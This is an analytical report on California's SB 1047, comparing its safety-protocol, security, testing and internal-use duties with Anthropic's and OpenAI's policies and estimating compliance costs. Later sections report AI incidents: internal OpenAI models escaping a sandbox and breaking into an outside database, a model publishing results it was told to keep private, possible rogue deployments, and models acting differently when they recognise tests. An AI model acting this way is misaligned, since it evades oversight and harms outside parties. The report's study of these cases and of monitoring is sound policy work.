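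Anthropic's policy is the most useful one to compare with the bill item by item. It came first, and many other companies modelled theirs on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI. The right-hand column below gives a judgement on whether the bill required more than Anthropic had promised. The 2026 entries come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

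| The bill's requirement | Anthropic, September 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 | More in the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, including against states | Lists of controls for each "AI Safety Level"; the next level, ASL-3, still under construction | ASL-3 controls maintained; stronger security recommended for the whole industry | Yes |
| Shutdown, and conditions for it | Pledge to pause if safeguards fell short | Pledges to delay, dependent on competitors; no shutdown procedure | Yes |
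| Requirements an outsider can check | Preset tests and numerical safety margins | "Strong argument" that the risk is contained | Yes, more so in 2026 |
| Regular testing | Evaluations every three months | Risk reports every three to six months | Little |
| Model's use in building other models | No threshold for AI research | Threshold for automated AI research | Yes in 2024 |
| Senior person responsible | Responsible Scaling Officer | The same | No |
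| Duty to follow the document | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a roughly yearly outside check of procedure | Yes |
| Publication | Public | Public, with disclosed redactions in risk reports | No |

In 2024, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both paired levels of dangerous capability with safeguards, and neither had legal force. Under the trial version of OpenAI's framework, the company would also stop developing a model if it still rated the model's risk "critical" after adding safeguards.

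Item B required that an outsider be able to check compliance, but Anthropic was moving away from commitments that were easy to check. Its first policy contained exact commitments, such as testing with a sixfold safety margin so that a model would not reach a dangerous capability between evaluations. On 15 October 2024, sixteen days after the veto, Anthropic replaced many of these with general requirements, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support precise margins. An outsider can easily check whether a company tested on time, but whether it made a "strong argument" that its model was safe is a matter of opinion. Item B, however, was about whether a developer had *followed* its requirements. A protocol would probably have passed if it required named staff to write a safety case and a named officer to sign it, and stopped training if she refused, however weak the case turned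 out to be.

Covering derivatives was a heavier demand. The June committee report pointed out how little extra training can change a model. It cited OpenAI's statement that behaviour starts to shift after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, and a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training, a ratio of 65 million to one. The enrolled bill's definition of a derivative covers fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning costs more than $10 million, so that clause leaves out the cheap fine-tunes that worried the committee. The protocol still had to account for them, because item D required the tests to assess the risks of modifications in general, and the bill counts fine-tuning of any size as a modification. Item E was newer still, as Anthropic's policy had no threshold for models that speed up AI research until the October revision.

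The strictest duty was to follow the protocol as written. Most of section 22603(a) is qualified by words such as "reasonable", but the developer had to "ensure" that it met this duty. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported four lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and changed a test without updating the policy. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none posed more than minimal risk. If the policy had been its protocol under SB 1047, each lapse would arguably have been a violation. The state could not have fined Anthropic for them, because fines for such violations required harm or an imminent threat, but an auditor would have had to list them in a report that Anthropic would have had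 to publish.

A sensible company would have limited what it promised in its safety protocol. Courts would have discouraged this, but only after something had gone wrong. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, they were to consider the protocol's quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. An evasive protocol would have made small violations less of a risk, but it would have left the company badly exposed to liability after a disaster.

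### The effort of writing one

The best evidence on effort is still Anthropic's account that its leaders spent months on the first version of its policy, which then proved ambiguous the first time it was applied to a product launch. The October review gives an idea of the ambiguities. It was unclear how the policy defined the interval between evaluations and whether staff could replace a placeholder test without amending the policy. The original three-month interval also turned out to be a mistake, because it made teams test often when they could have been improving the tests.

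If ten senior people, each costing the company $1 million a year, worked half-time on this for six months, the cost would be roughly $2.5 million. A later company could have spent less by borrowing from several published frameworks. One that already had a framework would mostly have needed to fit it to the nine items, which would cost about $670,000 if four people worked on it for two months at the same rate. A permanent compliance staff of three to five, at $500,000 each, would add $1.5 million to $2.5 million a year, although Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Officer.

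Keeping a policy up to date would have taken little extra work. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It already publishes each version by its effective date, so the only extra work would have been an email to the Attorney General. The yearly review would also have been light work for a company that revises its policy this often.

In its August letter, Anthropic described the requirement as adopting "some SSP" (a safety and security protocol), with the details up to the company. This slightly overstates the company's discretion. The enrolled text fixed nine headings and a standard of care, though it did leave the company to decide what went under each heading.

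### The "catch-22"

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the 5 June 2024 draft created a "catch-22" in which a developer needed the limited duty exemption to train a model but needed a trained model to get the exemption. This was a good criticism of the exemption, but it overstated the problem with the bill as a whole.

Under that draft, a developer "may determine" whether a model qualified for the exemption, so it could choose to train under the ordinary duties instead. A developer that claimed the exemption in good faith but was wrong could report the error within 30 days of finishing training and take the model out of operation until it complied. The draft also provided for another round of testing after training, when the developer could apply for the exemption with a trained model to examine.

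A developer without the exemption could not have started training while an unreasonable risk remained. This rule was a worse problem, and closer to what the chamber feared. Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, the developer would have had to predict them from smaller models, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised waiting.

The committee's amendments removed both the exemption and the bar on starting training. The committee found the exemption's timing confusing and thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models in a bill premised on the risk of large models. It replaced the bar on starting training with a duty to take other reasonable measures against unreasonable risks, which became the catch-all in the enrolled text. After June, a developer had to show that it had a plan but no longer had to certify anything about an untrained model.

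Until August, when the legislature let developers specify their tests later, the bill still required them to do so before training began. Anthropic had objected that a training run may last several months and that no company can completely list its later tests before the run begins. It had also identified a second "potential catch-22" in wording that seemed to bar outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. The June text applied the pre-use duties to any use of the model. The enrolled text solves this by exempting use for "reasonable evaluation".

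### What security and shutdown would have cost

In May 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. Laboratories and their critics now commonly use this scale. Level 3 should protect against criminal gangs and ordinary insider threats. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations.

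Anthropic's ASL-3 plan of October 2024 shows some of the work involved in protecting weights against skilled attackers other than the most capable states. Access to the weights is temporary and requires a hardware key and approval from more than one person. Researchers use tools that never expose the weights directly. Employees' computers run only approved software. Security staff plant fake weights to catch intruders, sweep offices for listening devices and hire outsiders to simulate attacks on the company. Anthropic wrote that many of these controls were already in place.

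No frontier laboratory is known to have claimed level 4 for its model weights. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can substitute for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but declines to commit to it unilaterally. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, stressed how much effort even the ASL-3 protections had taken and thought level 5 was not yet possible.

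SB 1047 required developers to guard against advanced persistent threats, but it cannot have required a guarantee against China's or Russia's best hackers. The protections had to be "reasonable", and a court would be unlikely to find every competent company in the industry unreasonable. They also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", so a developer could do less for a model that was less dangerous if stolen. Still, the bill named advanced persistent threats, and a company that made no serious attempt to resist them would have been in breach.

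In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that the standard must stop. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get at an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a respectable argument about which protections are appropriate. But recruiting employees is a classic method of the adversaries named in SB 1047, and the Attorney General could have argued that a company may not leave that threat out.

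Laboratories do not usually publish their security budgets, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If a company of 1,000 people needed 5 to 10 per cent of its staff on security to reach something like ASL-3, at $500,000 a year each including tools, it would spend $25 million to $50 million a year. It would have commercial reasons to spend most of this without the law, to protect a model that cost $100 million to train. If it already employed half the security staff it needed, the law would add $12.5 million to $25 million a year. If it already employed all of them, as Anthropic may have done, the law might add about $1 million for documentation.

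Security measures also slow researchers down. If a company employs 500 researchers at $1 million a year each, and they lose 1 per cent of their time to access requests and locked-down tools, that costs another $5 million a year. This cost, too, is attributable to the law only if the company would not have taken the same measures anyway.

Level 4 would have cost far more. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic has concluded that meeting some of its former commitments alone would be prohibitively costly. If a court had read "advanced persistent threats" as requiring level 4, security would have been by far the largest expense under the bill, and it might have stopped training runs altogether. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "reasonable", but a company's lawyers would have had to consider it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the bill prescribed no particular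 way of securing a model, which would have given companies flexibility but no certainty about when they had done enough.

The ability to shut down models would have cost little by comparison. A developer can stop a training run at any time, and it can stop serving a model by cutting off access. Most of the work is keeping a list of every copy, including intermediate versions saved during training, deciding who may order a shutdown, and practising it. Four engineers working for six months would cost about $1 million at $500,000 a year each. Copies on another company's cloud are harder to handle, since "controlled by a developer" could be read to include a model that Amazon hosts for Anthropic. The bill's separate rules for operators of large computing clusters would have helped, because they required the operator to be able to shut down customers' models too.

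Shutting a model down would have cost a developer more than building the ability to do so. A company that took its main model offline for a week would have lost a week's revenue from it and angered its customers. But the developer would have set the conditions for a shutdown, and would presumably have chosen ones it expected never to meet.

### Whether a run could have started on schedule

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to act on the bill, which would have left developers three months before the first duties applied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have adapted their frameworks fairly easily in that time. Engineers spend months preparing a large training run, working on chips, data and smaller trial runs, and lawyers can write a protocol during those months. Once a developer had published its protocol, it would have needed to do little more before the next run than check that the protocol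 still fitted.

Meta and xAI could have been late in finishing their policies. If Anthropic's leaders needed months to write one, a company that began drafting in October might not have finished by January. A delay of some weeks to the first training run of 2025 is plausible for a company that had ignored the law until it passed, but less so for one that had already promised governments at the Seoul summit a framework by February and had three others to copy from.

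Security work is harder to speed up, because restricting access to weights can mean rebuilding the tools that researchers use every day, and doing this during a training run is worse than doing it beforehand. The bill required the protections to be in place by the start of training, even though the risk of theft is small at that point because the weights are close to random. A company with weak security could therefore have had to choose between waiting a few months and starting with protections that a court might later find inadequate.

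Many developers would have started training, because the Attorney General could not have sought an injunction without knowing that something was wrong. These duties would probably have caused little delay, mainly because nobody would have checked compliance in advance. For the same reason, a hasty protocol could have been in place for a year before an outsider examined it closely.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

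On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version and dropped its best-known promise. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

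Part of the promise remains, with conditions. If Anthropic has a model that could automate its own research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

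Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said it might do so if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. Williams and Freund write that in 2023 this exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe, and that the second version widened it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

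SB 1047 would have required a developer to follow its safety protocol as written, but the developer would also have written the rules for changing it. Under Anthropic's own procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic could have included that procedure in its protocol. After a change, it would have had 30 days to publish the new text and send it to the Attorney General, who would have had no power to reject it.

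While the pause pledge was in its protocol, Anthropic could not lawfully have trained a model in breach of it. The company would have had to change the text publicly first. The bill would also have prohibited misleading statements about a protocol where these broke other state law, and protected employees who reported that their company was not following its protocol.

An amendment also could not have released a developer from the duty to take reasonable care. The new text would still have had to set out protections that met that standard, and the separate ban on using or releasing a model at an unreasonable risk would still have applied. But one of the factors for judging reasonable care was how a protocol compared with those of similar developers. If every laboratory dropped its pledge to pause, none would look worse than the others. Williams and Freund worry about this kind of imitation,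 although they viewed the rewrite fairly favourably and had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

Making protocols legally enforceable would probably have changed what companies put in them. Under the bill's definition, a protocol had to make compliance a condition of training the model, so goals that a company openly calls non-binding would not have qualified. Anthropic would have needed one document for the state and another for its non-binding goals. It now keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53, the successor law. A company with two such documents has little reason to put a pause pledge in the enforceable one, where the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce it.

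The bill would have partly answered Anthropic's complaint about competitors, since every covered developer doing business in California would have had the same duties. But the common minimum was a written plan and reasonable care. It did not include level 4 security or an agreed point at which everyone must stop, the commitments Anthropic said it could not keep alone.

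## Testing and safeguards before a model was used or released

Section 22603(b) would have applied once a developer had trained a covered model and wanted to use or release it. Before releasing a model to the public, the leading laboratories already do most of the testing the section would have required. SB 1047 would also have required them to finish that testing before their own employees started using the model, and there is much less evidence that they do this. At a laboratory that tests later, the requirement could have delayed internal use by several weeks and public release by much less.

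### The four duties

The version of the bill that the Legislature passed required the developer to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". A developer that concluded it was could still release the model if it added safeguards and the remaining risk was not unreasonable. The bill set no pass mark or minimum length for the tests.

SB 1047 did not count harm from readily available information as critical harm, so testing a model on textbook biology would prove little. A useful test has to measure what the model adds, for instance by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine.

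The bill would also have required the developer to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer would have had to keep these records for as long as the safety protocol, but the bill did not make clear how long that was for a model never released outside the company. The enrolled text required developers only to keep the records, although Zvi told readers that they would have to publish their test results. Auditors could have seen the records, and the Attorney General would have received the outcome of the assessment in the statement of compliance.

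The third duty was to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards for the model and its derivatives. A developer releasing a model publicly might train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter out harmful answers, and vet customers. A developer using a model internally would more likely limit which computers it could reach and run software to monitor what it did there.

Finally, the developer had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model. This duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible". Zvi contrasted it with AB 3211, another bill at the time, which called for watermarks that were 99 per cent reliable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also lists a duty to take any other necessary measures before release, but the enrolled text imposed that duty before training.

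### Current testing before release

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both combine automated tests with red teaming by specialists, according to Kumari's November 2026 overview, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Kumari notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. SB 1047 would have allowed this, because it would have required an outside auditor but no outside tester.

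The tests match the bill's list of harms fairly well. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its biology tests on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without help, has tested several OpenAI models for the ability to act autonomously and do AI research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists tests of whether the company's GPT-6.2 models attack systems outside their assigned task, take destructive actions, or obey unauthorised requests from other AI agents. These tests relate to the bill's category of harm from a model acting with little human oversight.

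A known weakness of such tests is that models increasingly recognise them. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although it had expected models to behave better when they knew someone was testing them. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. Test results can therefore be too high or too low as estimates of how often a model will misbehave, but still be useful for comparing models. The bill's standard was reasonable care, so a court would not have expected more certainty than the science could give.

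For a laboratory with a programme like OpenAI's, the assessment duty would have added little to the work before a public release.

### How long outside testers get

Laboratories often disclose how long they gave outsiders to test a model, but rarely how long their own tests took. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the outside testing periods from developers' system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) and testers' reports. The author used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and only spot-checked the results, so some entries may contain errors. Outsiders also tested many other models for periods that were not disclosed.

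| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
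| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, although METR's work took three weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the code also requires signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, and to give them adequate access.

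Outside testing periods appear to have become shorter. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and red teamers had about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. Some shortening is reasonable, because laboratories now release models more often and each differs less from the one before. The drop between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is more worrying, because the same British government institute had eight days to test the first and, within three months, only three working days to test the second.

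Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models deceive their developers, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. Apollo first received a version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and expected to need significant time to develop its experiments. SB 1047 would not have made Anthropic wait for Apollo, because the duty to assess the model fell on Anthropic itself. But after a disaster, a court deciding whether Anthropic had taken reasonable care could have considered how rigorous its investigation was, and might have given little weight to three days of outside testing.

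In late 2026 OpenAI began to give outsiders more time to examine its models and safeguards. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations would do this from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Zvi welcomed the programme but complained that it fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

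None of these sources gives the cost of a round of testing. At $500,000 a year per person, the rate assumed earlier for security staff, Apollo's team would cost about $1 million. A laboratory's own tests might take 30 people six weeks, which would cost about $1.7 million at the same rate. Both sums are small compared with the $100 million of computing that made a model subject to the bill, and the leading laboratories spend this money anyway.

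### Extra work under the bill

Recording safety tests in enough detail to repeat them would have been new work even for careful laboratories. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic warned that safety tests are hard to reproduce, and that results can change with details such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. Anthropic recommended that developers document their test settings so that others can repeat the tests. A full record would include the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Software can save most of this automatically, but somebody has to build it and check that nothing is missing.

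A government institute that tests a model may keep its questions on biological weapons secret, even from the developer. A developer that relied on those results in its assessment would have lacked the detail that the bill required it to record. The bill required these records only "as and when reasonably possible", which would probably have excused the developer. That wording would also have let developers finish the paperwork after release, so record-keeping would have added costs but was unlikely to cause delays.

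Tracing a model's actions is fairly easy while it runs on the developer's own servers, where logs can link each output to an account and a model version. It is harder when the model acts as an agent on other people's computers. The owner of a website under attack sees only the traffic's internet address, which does not identify the model. To comply, a developer would probably have kept better logs of what its agents did, and perhaps given them identification that other systems could check.

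The safety protocol would also have had to explain how tests accounted for later modifications. AI labs already do part of this by testing "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The bill's definition of a modification also included further training, new tools and combination with other software. Nobody can test every possible modification, so a developer would have had to choose the dangerous ones that seemed most likely. For example, it might have trained the model on virology papers and measured how much more the model could do.

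The table gives a rough cost for the first model under the bill. All the staffing and computing figures are assumptions.

| Extra work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable records | 4 engineers for 2 months at $500,000 a year | $0.3 million |
| Tracing the model's actions | 5 engineers for 6 months at $500,000 a year | $1.3 million |
| Tests of modified versions | 6 researchers for 2 months at $1 million a year, plus $1 million of computing | $2.0 million |
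| Total | | $3.6 million |

Later models would cost less, because the logging systems would already exist.

It is harder to put an upper limit on the cost of safeguards, because "appropriate" measures would have become more demanding as industry practice improved. After several incidents in 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of what its models do with tools inside the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it monitors. If a company spent $50 million a year (an assumed figure) running AI agents internally, monitoring them would cost another $10 million. Once OpenAI had adopted such a system, its competitors would have found it harder to argue that they did not need one, because SB 1047 required developers to consider industry best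 practice.

### Use inside the company

SB 1047 applied to "using" a model, which covered internal use, and exempted only use that was exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Other AI rules are less clear about whether "deploying" a model includes using it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, found that most of the legal definitions it examined could be read to include it.

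The exemption for training covered only the training of "the covered model", which most naturally means the model the developer was using. A model could therefore generate practice problems for its own further training before the developer had completed the assessment, but it could not write code for its successor until then. Asking employees to try the model in their daily work would usually have counted as use too, even if the company wanted to learn from the trial, because the purpose would not have been exclusively evaluation.

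When the legislature passed the bill in 2024, a few weeks without the newest model would have inconvenienced most researchers. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The same article reports that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal code a hundredfold in six months.

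The best outside evidence on how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These productivity estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

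These findings make the internal-use clause more expensive than it looked in 2024, but also strengthen the case for it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies often use helpful-only versions internally and can give internal models access that no customer gets, such as permission to read private code or launch training runs. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's internally deployed models can reach the internet, staff Slack messages and the company's infrastructure. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

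METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies or processes that run without the company's permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR expected that to change within months.

### Whether laboratories test before internal use

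Safety testing has traditionally focused on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticised the laboratories' policies, and METR's own past work, for this focus. Later that year, OpenAI said in a survey recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) that outside safety tests were completed after broad internal deployment. At least one other company answered "before", and at least one answered "partial". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

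The survey asked only about outside tests, so OpenAI may have run its own tests earlier, which would have been enough under SB 1047. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level of capability, and before deployment for those at the lower "High" level. But Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who had co-written a paper with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, told *Fortune* that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

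Anthropic's dates suggest that its employees get new models very soon after training. METR learned of three unreleased models, including "Model 4", which finished training in September or October 2026. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* uses METR's data on when most employees could use each model, and gives late September for Model 4. If both dates are right, most employees got the model soon after training ended, or may have had an early version before then. Anthropic could have tested earlier versions during training, so this does not prove that it skipped any tests.

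Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered its models as of 15 July. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. SB 1047 would have required Anthropic to assess the models itself before its employees used them for research, but it would not have made METR's review any faster.

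By November 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to what the bill would have required. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model advances to the next. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. If OpenAI follows this process and keeps good records, the clause would now add little to its work.

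### Incidents the clause would have missed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents with internal models, which the bill would have treated differently. In one, versions without safeguards escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Section 22603(b) would not have applied if OpenAI's evaluation of the models was "reasonable", but its pre-training cybersecurity duties would have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model before release could not have caught the problem either, because it arose much earlier in development.

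In the other, a model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub, a public website for code. Transformer describes the model as internally deployed. If employees were already using it for practical work, the bill would have required OpenAI to assess it and put reasonable safeguards in place first. Instead, OpenAI withdrew the model after the incident, trained it to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that could pause its work. It then tested the monitor by replaying a small set of past internal sessions. An employee quoted by Transformer wrote that withdrawing the model came "at expense to internal acceleration". The bill would have moved some of that slowdown to before the incident, when nobody could be sure it was necessary.

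### From the end of training to release

The example below compares two imaginary laboratories. One tests early versions of its model during training and waits for the results before letting employees use it. The other gives employees the model at once and tests it only before launch. All the durations are assumptions:

- The usual tests take six weeks, and the bill's extra tests of modified versions add one week.
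- Preparing the product takes ten weeks from the end of training.
- Both companies want their employees to use the model for at least four weeks before launch.
- The tests find nothing that requires major changes.

Week 0 is the end of training.

| Milestone | Tests early, no bill | Tests early, with bill | Tests late, no bill | Tests late, with bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests begin | Week −5 | Week −5 | Week 4 | Week 0 |
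| Tests end | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 10 | Week 7 |
| Internal use begins | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 0 | Week 7 |
| Public release | Week 10 | Week 10 | Week 10 | Week 11 |

The laboratory that tests early loses one week of internal use, which it could avoid by starting the tests a week sooner. The laboratory that tests late loses seven weeks of internal use but releases its model only one week late, because most of the testing runs alongside work on the product. It could release on schedule if three weeks of employee use were enough.

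In practice, the time between internal use and release varies. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If a company needed less time to prepare its product, testing would take up more of the schedule. If preparation took six weeks instead of ten, and there were no minimum period of internal use, the late tester could start testing when training ended and release in week 6 without the bill and week 7 with it.

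A delay in internal use could cost more than the tests themselves. At $1 million a year each, as in the earlier security estimate, 500 researchers cost $9.6 million a week. If the new model would make them 10 per cent more productive than they are with their current model, each week of delay costs about $1 million. If it would double their productivity, as estimates by Anthropic's employees imply, each week costs $9.6 million. A seven-week delay would then cost between $7 million and $67 million. The lower figure is safer to use because the higher one depends on employees' impressions of their own work.

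A company would not accept a seven-week wait for long when it could start testing earlier. If the late tester began five weeks before the end of training, as its competitor does, it would wait only two weeks. It could also shorten the assessment by assuming that the model was dangerous and applying its strongest safeguards. This would work best for internal use, where the company controls every computer that the model runs on. But the final model may behave differently from the unfinished version, so a careful developer would repeat the most important tests at the end of training.

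*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the law bar developers from using a new version of a model internally until a fixed number of days after they register it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. This would guarantee testers time, which SB 1047 did not, but it would also delay developers that had already finished their tests.

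The example also assumes the tests go well. If they revealed a serious danger, the developer would have had to keep the model from employees and customers until its safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The delay could have lasted far longer than seven weeks, and the bill set no limit on its length.

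## The ban on unreasonable risk, liability and open-weight models

Section 22603(c) would have barred a developer whose tests revealed a serious danger from using or releasing the model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would probably have changed few decisions about models that stay on the developer's own servers, because negligence law already made careless releases risky, but it could have stopped an open-weight release altogether.

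### What the ban covered

The California Legislature's final text would have barred a developer from using a covered model, or making it available for commercial or "foreseeably public" use, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban had the same exemptions as the pre-use duties, for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. It had no end date, so a developer that discovered a new danger six months after launch would have had to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

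The June version restricted fewer uses of a model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it prohibited only commercial or public use, so a developer could have kept using a dangerous model internally. But it applied if the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, which is easier to prove than that it "will cause or materially enable" one.

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under the formula, a defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the size of the loss times the reduction in its probability. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. A filter that costs $4 million and halves the chance prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so a reasonable developer installs it. A second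 filter that costs the same and halves the remaining chance prevents only $2.5 million, so the developer may leave it out. But nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. If the original chance was 20 per cent, the second filter would prevent an expected loss of $25 million.

Whether to release the model at all also depends on its benefits. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability partly because it lets courts consider benefits to outsiders, which stricter rules tend to suppress. Under the ban, a court could have weighed a model's value in finding and repairing software flaws against the risk that attackers would use it to exploit them.

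### How a court would have judged the developer

Under Section 22606(b), courts were to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with competitors' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive".

A court would have had perhaps five developers to compare, so one company's new safeguard could quickly have counted against the other four. The comparison would have done less to protect a company that only matched its competitors. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that following industry standards does not excuse a defendant if the whole industry takes too little care. He thinks customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, arguably suits AI better while practices are changing fast. Under that standard, a doctor is not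 negligent for following a respectable minority school of medicine. SB 1047 gave developers no such protection. A company that removed dangerous material from its training data instead of filtering the model's answers would have had to persuade a judge that its method was good enough.

The four considerations applied to "reasonable care", but the ban did not use that phrase and depended instead on whether the risk was unreasonable. A developer who tested carefully but missed something could therefore arguably have broken the ban. A court would probably have avoided this result by asking what a careful developer could have foreseen, as courts do in negligence cases. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which does not settle the question.

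### Penalties, injunctions and damages

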